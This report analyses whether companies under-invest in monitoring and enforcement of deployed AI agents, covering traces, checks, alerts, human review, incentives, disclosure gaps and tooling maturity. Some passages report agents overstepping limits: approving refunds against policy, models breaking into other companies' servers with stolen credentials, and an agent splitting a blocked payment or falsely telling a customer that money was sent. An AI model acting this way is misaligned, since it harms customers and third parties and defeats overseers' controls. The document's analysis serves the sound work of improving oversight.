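# Whether industry under-invests in monitoring and enforcement for deployed AI agents, and why

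## What monitoring and enforcement involve, and what counts as too little

An AI agent is a system in which a language model, the kind of program that powers chatbots, chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools. A chatbot can tell a customer that a parcel is late, while an agent can also look the parcel up, order a replacement and send the customer money. Companies use agents to write code, run business software and answer the public, and the tools they give agents have become more consequential. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that between November 2024 and February 2026, tools for direct action, such as editing files, running code or making payments, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use.

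The organisation that deploys an AI agent, the deployer, has to decide how much to spend on detecting and stopping its mistakes. Monitoring means recording what a deployed agent does and checking the record for failures, during the action or afterwards. Enforcement means automatically blocking an action, holding it for approval, undoing it, or shutting the agent down. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that companies are too slow in building the means to do both. Their claim is hard to assess because "too little" has at least three meanings, and a company that does too little by one may do enough by another.

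An online retailer might have a customer-service agent that can read orders, search the returns policy, write to customers and issue refunds of up to €500. Digital Today reported that Suja Viswesan, a cybersecurity executive at IBM, described a similar agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds by itself.

How much trouble such an agent can cause depends on its action-space and its autonomy. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) distinguishes the two in its guidance for companies, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026; updated in May, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, 2026). Action-space is the range of things the agent has permission to do. The retailer's agent has a modest action-space, in which only the refund tool is dangerous. Autonomy is the agent's freedom to decide when and how to act. The agent's behaviour is much harder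 to predict if the retailer tells it to use its own judgement instead of following a fixed procedure (find the order, check the return date, pay).

### From the trace to the response

Suppose a customer writes that a pair of headphones arrived broken and asks for €180 back. The model reads the message and calls a tool that looks up the order. It then searches the returns policy, calls the refund tool with the amount, receives a confirmation and writes a reply. The trace is the step-by-step record of every model call, tool call and result in that run. Without it, nobody at the retailer can work out later whether the agent paid because the order record supported the claim or because the customer was insistent. Observability is the industry's term for being able to work this out from the records.

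Keeping traces is easy for one refund. But Srikumar and Nguyen, who use a bank's agents as their example, point out that logging every reasoning step and tool call becomes impractical at volume, and that the data sits with several companies that do not share it. The retailer's data is also split between companies, on a smaller scale. The order history is in its own database, while the model's developer may hold details of the model calls and the payment company holds the record of the transfer.

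The next step is an automatic check, which can be a fixed rule or a second model. A fixed rule compares the refund call with a condition and gives the same answer every time. For example, AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, publishes a sample that lets an agent process refunds only below $500. Such rules take little computing, but they don't account for context, so a €180 refund passes whether or not the headphones were broken. A second model can read the trace and judge whether the refund fits the policy and the facts of the order. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds quality evaluations and policy controls* describes a commercial version, which samples live conversations and scores them on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and choice of tool. Scoring an agent's work against a standard is called evaluation, and here it is applied to live runs. It takes more computing than a rule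 does, and the second model also makes mistakes.

What the check can see matters as much as which kind it is. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) defines a monitor as a program that computes a function

f : (I × O)⁺ → V

where I is the set of possible inputs to the system, O the set of possible outputs, and V the set of verdicts, for instance "fine" and "violation". The small plus sign means that the function takes a sequence of one or more input-output pairs. A check that looks only at the latest pair will pass three separate refunds of €200 on one €200 order, since each is under the limit. A check that keeps the whole sequence in view can catch the third, or better, the second. The paper reserves "monitoring" for checks that run in real time and calls the later examination of past behaviour auditing. Monitoring in the broader sense takes in both, and the retailer has reason to want both: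 a real-time check to stop a bad payment, and a monthly look back to find the pattern that no single payment revealed.

When a check finds something, it raises an alert. IMDA suggests alerts for events such as an attempt at unauthorised access or repeated failed calls to a tool. Alerts can also follow averages instead of single events. AWS's example is an alert when politeness scores fall by more than 10 percent over eight hours. Choosing the threshold is difficult. Suppose the retailer's agent issues 10,000 refunds a month and 200 of them are wrong. A second model that catches 150 of the 200, and also flags 3% of the 9,800 correct ones, produces 444 alerts. About two in three are false positives, harmless actions that the monitor marks as a problem. Reviewing the alerts at three minutes each would take a person about 22 hours a month.

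That person is the human review stage, who sees the request, the evidence and the proposed refund, and approves, rejects or changes it. IMDA advises companies to keep such requests short and clear, and to audit the reviewers too, because people who see too many alerts stop reading them properly and people who work with a reliable machine come to trust it too much. Bringing in a person doesn't always solve the problem, either. Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* describes research which found that handing a chat to a person preserved service quality when the question was beyond the AI's abilities, but could fail to do so once the customer was already upset.

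The last stage is the response. The retailer can block the refund, hold it until a reviewer approves it, withdraw the agent's access to the refund tool while leaving it to answer questions about deliveries, or shut the agent down. In a survey for the communications company Sinch, 74% of respondents said they had shut down or rolled back an AI agent that dealt with customers, as ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* reported. Undoing the action is a weak option for this agent. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society, lists financial transactions among the irreversible actions, along with deleting data and sending messages. An alert that arrives an hour after the payment may help the retailer improve its rules for later refunds, but it will probably not bring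 the money back.

Companies do not always plan in advance what to do once a monitor has detected an anomaly. The lack of a clear plan was one complaint reported in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which collected the views of more than 250 participants in workshops that the US standards institute NIST held in 2025.

### Monitoring, enforcement and limits by design

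The same software can monitor or enforce, depending on one setting. AWS lets a deployer attach a rule to an agent's tools and choose whether a violation stops the call or is only logged. If a €700 refund breaks the rule, the first option prevents it, while the second only lets the retailer find out about it. *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (Cruz, 2026) builds on this difference, arguing that observability tools record what an agent did so that engineers can study it, but do not change the outcome while the agent is running.

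Limits by design are restrictions the company sets in advance on what an agent can reach. The retailer could give the agent no refund tool, let it read only the orders of the customer it is talking to, or test new versions in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a refund moves no real money. IMDA advises granting only the minimum tools and data the task needs. The distinction between limits and enforcement is not always clear. A spending cap is a limit if the refund tool cannot send more than €500, and enforcement if a separate check reads each request and rejects the large ones. *guardscope* (2026), a study of which agent actions such controls actually check, sorts earlier work similarly, into separate categories for observing behaviour, checking tool calls against policy, screening content and restricting access.

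The distinction affects spending, because a company with tight limits can defend a small monitoring budget. Srikumar and Nguyen answer that limits alone assume the company can predict the failures, and monitoring exists for the ones it cannot. Fortune reports that Air Canada's chatbot, for example, told customers about a refund policy that did not exist. Taking away a refund tool would not prevent that. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of research on specifying and enforcing safe behaviour, warns that enforcement that blocks individually unsafe actions does not ensure the agent completes the task safely, and recommends adding human approval for high-stakes decisions. If a rule blocks the retailer's agent from paying €600, the agent may try two payments of €300, or may wrongly tell the customer that the money is on its way.

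### Who could pay for each part

At least three kinds of company could pay for monitoring and enforcement. One is the developer, which trains the model that the agent runs on. It can build checks into the model service and spread their cost over all its customers. But it doesn't know the retailer's business, and it cannot tell a correct €180 refund from a wrong one without the order record. Rao and colleagues cite earlier research finding that developers do not know how their models are being used unless a deployer monitors that use or passes the information back.

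Makers of agent frameworks, the software kits from which companies assemble agents, decide what a trace contains by default. They could pay once to improve these records for everyone who builds with the kit. According to *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, a report by Partnership on AI, the frameworks do not consistently generate the records that companies need for monitoring. Makers of monitoring products pay to develop checks and then charge for them, often by use. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announces usage-based prices for policy checks, so a retailer that checks every tool call pays more than one that checks a few.

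The deployer therefore pays most of the running costs. The retailer pays the usage fees and the reviewers' wages, and loses some sales when a false positive keeps an honest customer waiting. IMDA holds that deployers remain accountable for what their agents do, and advises them to specify in their contracts which obligations fall on outside suppliers. At the NIST workshops, however, participants were still asking who should do the monitoring and who is responsible for fixing the problems it finds. One said that without customer buy-in, customers have no incentive to pay for monitoring as an extra feature. Sellers have little reason to build monitoring that customers won't pay for.

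### Three yardsticks for "too little"

Under-investment means spending less than some standard requires, and the simplest standard is what the company says it needs. If the retailer's managers say they need to check every refund and the company checks one in ten, it falls short of its own standard. Most of the available numbers are of this kind because researchers can collect them with a questionnaire. The answers can overstate the need, since managers can say "we need more monitoring" without having to act on it. They can also understate it, since a company that has never looked for failures may see no need to look.

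A stricter yardstick is the company's own interest. The retailer should keep adding checks until the next euro spent would no longer save more than a euro of its own losses. Companies can misjudge where that point is. Srikumar and Nguyen say that engineering budgets, rather than the risk of each deployment, now drive decisions on what to monitor, and a participant quoted by Rao and colleagues warned that organisations without enough AI experts develop blind spots and overconfidence. A retailer that underspends by mistake loses its own money, and better information alone should fix the problem.

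The third yardstick is the interest of everyone affected. It also counts external harm, which is the loss from an agent's failure that falls on people other than the company that chose how much to monitor. A company can monitor enough to serve its own interest and still monitor too little by this yardstick, as invented but plausible figures for the refund agent show.

Suppose the agent holds 100,000 conversations a month, of which 10,000 end in a refund averaging €60. As before, 200 refunds are wrong, and a second model that reads each refund before payment catches 150 of them. That saves the retailer €9,000 and costs €3,000 in computing and reviewers' time. In 100 conversations a month, the agent also reveals one customer's address and order history to somebody else. A check on every outgoing message would stop 90 of these leaks and cost €6,000. Each leak costs the retailer €20 in complaints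 and lost business, and costs the customer €100 in fraud, worry and wasted time.

| Extra check | Monthly cost | Retailer's loss avoided | Customers' loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model reads each refund | €3,000 | €9,000 | none |
| Second model reads every outgoing message | €6,000 | €1,800 | €9,000 |

A retailer that looks after its own interest buys the check on refunds and declines the check on messages, which would cost it €6,000 to save €1,800. Its €3,000 budget is exactly right by the second yardstick. By the third it is €6,000 short, because the check on messages would prevent €10,800 of loss in all. In general, if a check costs c and prevents n failures, each of which costs the company p and other people e, the company has no reason of its own to buy a check that is nonetheless worth having whenever

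np < c < n(p + e).

The gap depends on e. If a leak cost the customer less than about €47, the check on messages would not be worth €6,000 to anyone, and the small budget would pass both tests. The gap also closes if a court, a contract or an insurer makes the retailer bear the customer's €100 loss. The third yardstick must also include the harm that monitoring itself does to outsiders, such as delays for honest customers and the loss of privacy when a machine reads every message.

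The conflict is sharper when the agent wrongly refuses a refund. If it refuses €60 that it should have paid, the retailer keeps the money. For society as a whole, the €60 is only a transfer, and the loss is the customer's time and trouble. But the retailer's accounts look better for the mistake unless the customer fights or leaves. Entrepreneur magazine describes companies that judge their service bots by how many customers they deflect. A company with that target has little use for a monitor that finds wrongful refusals. One NIST workshop participant made the broader point that makers and deployers lack requirements or incentives to worry about harm to people.

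### Four views

One view is that companies buy too little monitoring because they pay its full cost, while customers and others bear much of the loss when agents fail. Another is that the tools are new, and spending lags behind deployment for now but is catching up. A third is that limited monitoring is often sensible, because many agents do low-stakes work within narrow permissions and further checks would cost more than they save. A fourth is that companies should spend their money on preventing agents' mistakes instead of recording them.

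These views differ on matters of fact. What share of deployed agents run without checks, and is it falling? How much does one more check cost, and how many failures does it prevent? Have deployers or others paid for the failures, and do law, contracts and insurance make the company that set the monitoring budget pay for them? When a company buys monitoring, how often does it give the monitor the power to stop anything?

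## The view that companies have too little reason to pay for monitoring

According to the incentives argument, a company can understand the risks of its agents and still spend too little on monitoring, because spending more would lose it money. Some of the benefit goes to customers, as with the retailer's leaked addresses, and some to other companies that learn from the failures it detects.

The theory is older than AI agents. In his 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that bad incentives cause at least as much computer insecurity as bad technology. He expected trouble wherever the party that could protect a system is not the one that suffers when it fails.

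### What practitioners told NIST

The fullest testimony that this applies to AI comes from NIST AI 800-4, a study by Rao and colleagues that NIST published in March 2026. The researchers held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts from universities and companies, along with specialists from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' remarks by kind of monitoring and kind of problem. The researchers also collected 87 papers, starting with 23 on monitoring and adding others from citations and participants' suggestions.

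Five groups of problems affected every kind of monitoring: incentives, a lack of trusted methods, poor visibility into AI systems, the pace of change, and cost. On incentives, participants described a "move fast and break things" attitude among developers, even in fields where mistakes are serious. They also saw little incentive to report incidents, and noted that much of the relevant information is proprietary. The remark that customers won't pay for monitoring unless they already want it also belongs to this group. On cost, participants said some organisations avoid monitoring because it is expensive, so either the price must fall or companies must become willing to pay more.

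One participant, however, complained that compliance had become so burdensome that approval for a field study could take months. Some rules meant to make organisations careful may therefore lead them to monitor less.

These are participants' opinions, and Rao and colleagues do not report how many held each one. People who attend a workshop on monitoring probably think there should be more of it. They also spoke in spring 2025, early in the shift towards agents that take direct action. Their remarks are good evidence that people in the industry recognise these incentives, but we can't tell from them how much monitoring the incentives prevent.

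### Losses that fall on other people

Anderson's main example is fraud at cash machines, which were similar across countries with different rules about who bore the losses. If an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless, and epidemics of fraud followed.

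The same thing can happen without any dispute. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian, who observed that people might happily spend $100 on software to protect their own computers but would be unlikely to spend even $1 to stop those computers being used to attack Amazon.

Suppose failures by a company's agents cause an expected loss of €1,000,000 a year. The company bears 30% of it, in refunds, repairs and lost business, and customers and others bear the rest. Monitoring would cost €200,000 a year and halve the loss, saving €500,000 in total, well above its cost. But the company would save only €150,000, so it declines to buy the monitoring because it would lose €50,000 a year by doing so.

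With these figures the company would buy if its share of the loss rose above 40%, or if the price fell below €150,000.

Most companies can choose a level of monitoring between full and none. Suppose a basic package, with simple logs and a few fixed rules, costs €50,000 and prevents a fifth of the loss.

| Option | Yearly cost | Saving for everyone | Saving for the company | Company's net result |
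|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic package | €50,000 | €200,000 | €60,000 | gains €10,000 |
| Full monitoring | €200,000 | €500,000 | €150,000 | loses €50,000 |

The company buys the basic package. It can then say in a survey that it monitors its agents, even though the full package would leave everyone better off by a total of €150,000 compared with the basic one. External harm is therefore compatible with nearly every company having some monitoring.

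A low budget doesn't prove that external harm is the cause, either. A company that bears the whole loss, but wrongly believes it to be €300,000, also expects monitoring to save it €150,000 and declines to pay for it. The two companies look the same from outside, but the misinformed one needs better information, while the one that bears only part of the loss would need to bear a larger share.

According to Anderson, American banks suffered less cash machine fraud than European ones although they spent less on security, because they spent it more effectively. Bad incentives had made the European banks careless about what their larger security budgets achieved. A company with agents could likewise spend a lot on monitoring that protects its own interests, such as tracking its computing bill, and very little on detecting leaks of customers' data. Total spending is therefore a poor test of this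 view. A better test is whether companies watch more closely for failures that cost them money than for failures that cost other people money. One remark from the NIST workshops fits that pattern. A participant said that downstream users can adapt models to produce child sexual abuse material, and that many organisations do not monitor for it.

Agents harmed outsiders several times in 2026. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases in which models broke into other organisations' systems, including one in July in which OpenAI's AI used stolen credentials and an unknown vulnerability to enter the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, a week before OpenAI announced that its AI was responsible. Several of these break-ins, including those by models from Google, Meta and Anthropic, happened while companies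 were testing the models, so they are weak evidence of how customers' agents behave. But the costs still fall as the theory describes, because the developer decides how closely to watch its model and the organisation that was broken into has to clean up.

### The race to deploy

Monitoring takes time to build, and in some markets delay can seriously harm a company. Anderson gives three reasons why software markets reward whoever arrives first. A product becomes more valuable as more people use it, the first copy costs a great deal while later copies cost almost nothing, and customers find it expensive to switch. All three tend to produce one dominant company, so competitors rush to become it. Anderson writes that the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" is perfectly rational in such a market.

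Platform sellers have another reason to delay security. Anderson and Moore point out in *The Economics of Information Security* that a new platform must attract outside developers, and that security can make their work harder. Sellers therefore tend to ignore security while winning customers, then add too much of it to lock those customers in. Makers of agent frameworks are in a similar position, because a framework that recorded every step and asked for approval before every payment would be harder to build with than a rival that did neither.

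Delay raises the cost of monitoring in the earlier calculation. Suppose that setting up the monitoring delays the launch by three months, and the company loses €40,000 in savings for each month without the agent. The monitoring then costs €320,000 in the first year instead of €200,000. It is still worthwhile for the company and everyone else combined, since it saves €500,000. But the company will now buy it only if it bears more than 64% of the loss, up from 40%.

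Developers talk as if they are in such a race. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter describing intense competitive pressure on each company not to slow down alone (reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The letter is about the pace of AI research and does not mention monitoring customers' agents, but the pressure it describes would give companies more reason to avoid any safeguard that causes delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as calling a six-week delay "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

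The argument is weaker for deployers. An online retailer's customers gain nothing when other people use the same refund agent, so the retailer can't win a dominant position by launching first. It may still worry that a competitor with agents will have lower costs. But it can launch with basic monitoring and add more later. If it does, the race delays monitoring but doesn't permanently reduce it, unless each new version or new agent starts the race again.

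### Buyers who cannot judge safety

Companies might pay for monitoring if safer agents sold better, but buyers would first have to recognise a safer agent. Anderson explains the difficulty with an example from the economist George Akerlof. A town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who expect an even chance of either will offer $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons remain for sale. Once the buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000.

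An agent with good monitoring costs more to produce. If a retailer can't distinguish it from an agent whose seller merely promises good monitoring, the retailer has no reason to pay more for it, and the seller has no reason to build it. Anderson and Moore add that software sellers often don't know how secure their own products are, so even an honest seller may be unable to tell the retailer how good the monitoring is.

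Buyers can learn less from published information about an agent's safety than about its other features. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, collected what developers had published about 30 prominent agents by the end of 2025. They looked for 45 pieces of information on each agent, eight of which concerned safety, evaluation and social impact. They found nothing for 17% of all 1,350 entries, and nothing for 56% (135) of the 240 safety entries. Agents sold to businesses had the largest gaps, with 66% of their safety entries empty, compared with 44% for chat assistants.

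Staufer and colleagues found that the developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and they found no information about outside testing for 23. Only four agents had a safety document about the agent itself rather than the underlying model. Twelve agents gave customers no way to track usage, or only notified them when they reached a usage limit. For many of the business agents, public documents did not make clear whether customers could monitor individual runs. Developers were more forthcoming about ability than safety. Nine agents had published scores on capability tests, but these agents often lacked published safety evaluations.

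These figures measure disclosure. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, and a developer that publishes nothing may still monitor carefully or share documents privately with large customers. Some of the gaps may also be uncorrected mistakes, since companies had four weeks to correct the entries and substantive comments came back for only four of the 30 agents. But the lemons argument requires only a gap in disclosure, because it depends on what buyers can observe. A small retailer that compares agents by their public documents can observe very little.

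The usual remedy is an independent certificate, but certificates also have incentive problems. Anderson describes how the American government once evaluated the secure products it relied on, while under later European and international schemes the sellers paid for the evaluations and could look for the evaluator who asked the fewest questions. Today's business agents often come with certificates for general data security. HubSpot, a business-software company, had an outside firm try to break into its agent platform, but Staufer and colleagues found that HubSpot published neither the method nor the results. Monitoring products may have the same difficulty. At the NIST workshops, a participant asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools.

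### Formats and incident data that everyone could use

Some parts of monitoring are useful mainly when many companies adopt them. One monitoring product could read traces from every framework if they were all recorded in the same format, and companies that pooled their records of failures could prepare for mistakes they had not yet experienced. No single company benefits enough from a shared format or pooled records to pay for them on behalf of the rest.

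Anderson and Moore compare security to the defence of a medieval city. If each family guards one stretch of the wall, the city's safety depends on the laziest family. In a long war of attrition, it depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. In Varian's mathematical model of that second case, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does the work, and everyone else relies on it. Incident data probably works the same way, because each report adds to a common stock. Under this model, a few companies would contribute most of the reports, and many would only read them.

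Companies have even less incentive to report incidents, because reporting takes work and exposes them to embarrassment and lawsuits, while their competitors learn from the incident without taking those risks. KTVU reports that Google's Gemini model hacked into three companies in May 2026, and that Google disclosed this in September after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*. Anthropic, by contrast, reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs that summer and announced without being asked that its model Claude had hacked three organisations.

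The system for collecting reports is also poor. In the literature that Rao and colleagues reviewed, incident databases each use their own criteria, and no central body receives reports. Workshop participants complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Even companies that want to contribute might have to withhold agents' activity logs, because the logs can contain personal data that companies may not legally share without consent.

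The history of internet security suggests that a common trace format has a better chance of spreading if a company can benefit from adopting it alone. Anderson and Moore note that more secure versions of some core internet protocols existed for years without wide adoption, because each company gained little until the others had joined. Two other security protocols, SSH and IPsec, did spread, because a company could use either one on its own systems straight away. Fax machines spread in the same way, as companies first bought them to connect their own offices. A common trace format should therefore do well if it helps a company's engineers fix their own agent. One that only helps compare failures between companies will probably need a regulator, or a few very large customers, to insist on it.

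### No single owner inside the company

A company can also fail to buy monitoring that is in its own interest if no single team is responsible for it. Suppose that, of the €300,000 yearly loss borne by the company above, €120,000 falls on customer service, €100,000 on the legal department and €80,000 on the engineers who repair the damage. A check that costs €100,000 and halves the loss would save the company €150,000. But customer service would save only €60,000, and the other two departments less. If each has its own budget and nobody decides for all three, the company won't buy the check.

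This is the external-harm problem on a smaller scale, with other departments bearing the harm instead of customers. It is much easier to fix, though, because senior managers can give one team both the budget and the responsibility without involving a court or regulator.

There is little direct evidence of how often this happens, and some of it comes from surveys by Splunk and Monte Carlo, which sell monitoring software. Staufer and colleagues show that responsibility is divided between companies even before any department is involved. They describe an agent built on HubSpot's platform as a joint product of HubSpot and its customer. HubSpot can't foresee every use, and the customer can't inspect how the underlying model behaves. Platforms for building agents generally offer safeguards as optional modules, so someone at the customer's company has to decide to switch them on. If the sales department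 built the agent and the security department doesn't know about it, there may be nobody to make that decision.

Individual managers' interests can also differ from their employer's. Anderson observes that managers often buy products they know to be second-rate from big-name suppliers, because this makes them less likely to lose their jobs when something goes wrong. With AI agents, a manager might similarly rely on whatever monitoring a big-name supplier includes, even if it suits the task badly.

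### The losses companies bear and the costs they accept

Companies do bear much of the harm their agents cause. An agent that approves wrong refunds gives away its owner's money, and the databases that agents have deleted often belonged to the companies using them. For failures like these, the company's share of the harm may be close to 100%, and in the calculation above a share over 40% made full monitoring worth buying. Harm to others can also reach the company later, as it did with the European banks, which stopped being complacent when the fraud became widespread.

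Some companies also make large sacrifices for safety. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that Anthropic had often given up revenue, or much of its lead over competitors, for its mission. In the most relevant example, quoted in Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most advanced ones, because its misuse classifiers were not good enough. These classifiers automatically detect attempts to use a model for harm, such as a cyberattack. The company had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, both decisions were separate from a six-week delay in training its next model. For that delay, Anthropic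 was moving well over 100 people into security, alignment (work on making models behave as intended) and monitoring.

OpenAI, like Anthropic, has held something back. It stopped the rollout of its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU. A simple theory in which companies always choose speed would not predict such decisions.

Amodei argues that competition can also reward caution. Anthropic asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Amodei writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice afterwards. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice to seem a good fit for the job, which would mislead other companies about how much the practice matters.

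The pause is strong evidence that a developer will sometimes give up sales until its safeguards improve. However, outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that the company had continued to release new models in recent months. The misuse filters also address a different danger from most of those discussed here, because they catch people who want to do harm with a model. A retailer mostly needs to catch an agent that makes mistakes while serving honest customers. The limit on internal use is the closer parallel, since Anthropic was both the developer and the deployer and restricted the model until it could monitor it properly.

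Amodei does not present voluntary restraint as enough either. In the same essay, Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and proposes that the government have the power to block the release of dangerous models. In passages that thezvi quotes, Amodei says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and that new laws should not weaken companies' existing liability for harm. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, criticises much of the essay but supports giving the government that power. Lifland expects it to cause many problems but prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

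The reply is weakest for deployers, who pay most of the running costs of monitoring. Anthropic and OpenAI are well known, reporters follow their decisions closely, and recruits may choose an employer for its safety record. A retailer that leaks a few addresses a month faces little of that pressure. Whether it buys the better monitor depends mainly on the price and on how much of its customers' loss it has to bear, which courts and insurers partly decide.

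## The view that the tools are immature and spending is catching up

The incentives argument depends on retailers being able to buy good monitoring, and there may not be much to buy. Companies began giving agents consequential tools so recently that many monitoring products are unfinished and the standards are still changing. On this view, the shortfall is temporary and should shrink as monitoring tools improve, even if the law doesn't change.

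Srikumar and Nguyen write that no mature infrastructure exists for monitoring agents at the scale companies now deploy them. They point to Google DeepMind, which in June 2026 published a plan for monitoring the agents that write code and act on its own internal systems. Google expected to need "increasingly costly measures to contain and oversee them". The company has plenty of money and engineers, so a small budget is unlikely to be its main difficulty. Srikumar, Chmielinski and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI and Microsoft, had already written for Partnership on AI that controls on agents need more technical capacity, shared evaluation methods and baseline norms before they become reliable at scale.

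The research is young too. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) screened 4,767 records from January 2019 to March 2026 for work on checking whether agents behave acceptably, and kept 262 papers, 209 of them from 2025 or 2026. That partly reflects the search terms, since hardly anyone wrote about "LLM agents" in 2019. The largest group, 105 papers, dealt with how well agents behave on their tasks. Only 14 dealt with whether behaviour stays acceptable over time, so an engineer who wants to know whether a refund agent is slowly becoming too generous has little research to draw on.

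### What the records leave out

Partnership on AI's finding that agent frameworks do not consistently generate the records companies need matters a great deal to this view, because a monitor can check only what the agent's software records. *KI-Agenten* (2026), published in November by the German technology magazine t3n, also reports that the common frameworks do not reliably supply the data for the real-time monitoring that authorities in the EU and the US want.

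*Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes how limited monitoring is on Agentverse, a platform that hosts agents. To find out what an agent did, a developer has to query a log repeatedly and scan the messages. The log covers only recent activity, and the platform offers no searchable history, traces, cost tracking or alerts for unexpected behaviour. If the retailer ran its refund agent there and a customer disputed an old refund, the retailer might have no record of what the agent did. But the paper also notes that products such as LangSmith, AgentOps and Langfuse already offer tracing and cost tracking, which Agentverse had not yet adopted.

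Records can also omit the most important details. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, offers a tracing tool for agents that does not store the contents of messages or tool calls unless the developer turns this on. With the default settings, the retailer could see that its agent called the refund tool but not how much it asked the tool to pay. There are good privacy reasons for this default, but a company that never changes it will have trouble finding wrong refunds.

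Hidden steps limit even monitoring methods that need no access to the model itself. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) proposes measuring how varied an agent's actions are, so that engineers notice when the agent becomes more erratic or more rigid than usual. If the framework hides intermediate steps or tool calls, the monitor can measure only part of the agent's behavior. The method was tested on only three tasks, each run once per framework, but a larger test would not remove this limitation.

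A complete record of what an agent did doesn't establish whether it did the right thing. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) explains why the usual ways of checking software fail for agents. Engineers usually treat a web service as healthy if it returns the code 200 ("OK"), but an agent that refunds the wrong customer can return the same code. Mistakes may also surface long after their cause, as when an agent reads an out-of-date memory at step 3 and fails at step 18. Engineers also haven't agreed on how much of an agent's activity to examine at once. A single model call is too small a unit, and examining a whole run takes a lot of resources. Comparing many runs of the same task would reveal more, but a live service rarely repeats a task often enough.

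Older monitoring products do not help much with AI agents because they measure things like processor load, network delay and the share of calls that succeed. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) argues that the quality of an agent's work can decline without changing any of these measurements, so engineers find the decline only by reading logs one at a time.

### What a shared trace format does

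OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for the records software produces about its own operation. Its conventions for AI standardize the names and structure of the parts of a trace. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) explains that each agent run, model call and tool call becomes a span, which is one timed step of a trace. In the headphones example, one span would cover the whole conversation, and shorter spans inside it would cover the order lookup, the policy search and the refund. A monitoring product that reads this format can find every refund call, whichever framework the retailer used.

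Without a common format, records from different agent frameworks have to be converted before anyone can compare them. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) compared the safety of agents on several frameworks. For Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, which it ran from a command line, it collected session files after each run. For agents built with OpenAI's and Google's development kits, it needed extra code to capture each action as it happened. It converted everything into one format, which included the tool's name, its inputs and result, the sender and recipient of each message, and the time. A company with agents on several frameworks has to do the same work, and redo some of it whenever a framework changes.

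The format also matters when agents pass work to one another. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* describes a system of five agents, each with its own log. To follow one request, an engineer has to join the logs of every agent that handled it. If the agents passed a common identifier along with the request, the engineer could follow it directly.

In 2025 the standard was still at an early stage. OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability* described experimental conventions for models, a draft convention for agent applications, and discussion of a common one for frameworks. It also described two ways to produce the records. A framework can have the recording code built in, as CrewAI does, which works immediately but adds bulk for users who don't want it and can fall behind the standard. Or the deployer can install a separate package, which is more flexible but may be outdated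 or incompatible. Records are inconsistent partly because two companies using the same framework may have installed different packages.

The conventions have spread since then but aren't finished. Digital Applied (2026), a guide from a digital agency, reports that version 1.39 added details of calls made through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. Snowflake, a data company, is basing a new agent-monitoring product on the conventions and has tested it with LangChain and with Anthropic's and OpenAI's agent kits. But in July 2026, *Towards an Agent Operating System* still described the agent conventions as work in progress and noted that the spans do not capture where a piece of reasoning came from or how fresh a remembered fact is. A company can therefore adopt the format now and expect some products to read it, but the format may still change.

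### What the products cover

In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) examined the documentation of 22 products for running, monitoring and controlling agents. They rated each product's coverage of four layers of this work as full, partial or absent. The first layer is control of an individual agent, for instance by checking each action against a rule. The second is the interaction between agents, and the third is human oversight, such as approval requests and shutdown switches. The fourth is the operation of a whole fleet of agents, including traces, costs and the gradual release of new versions.

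| Type of product | Individual agent | Interaction between agents | Human oversight | Fleet operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails and gateways (6 products) | 67% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Observability and evaluation (9) | 11% | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| Software for coordinating agents and human approvals (7) | 86% | 0% | 100% | 14% |
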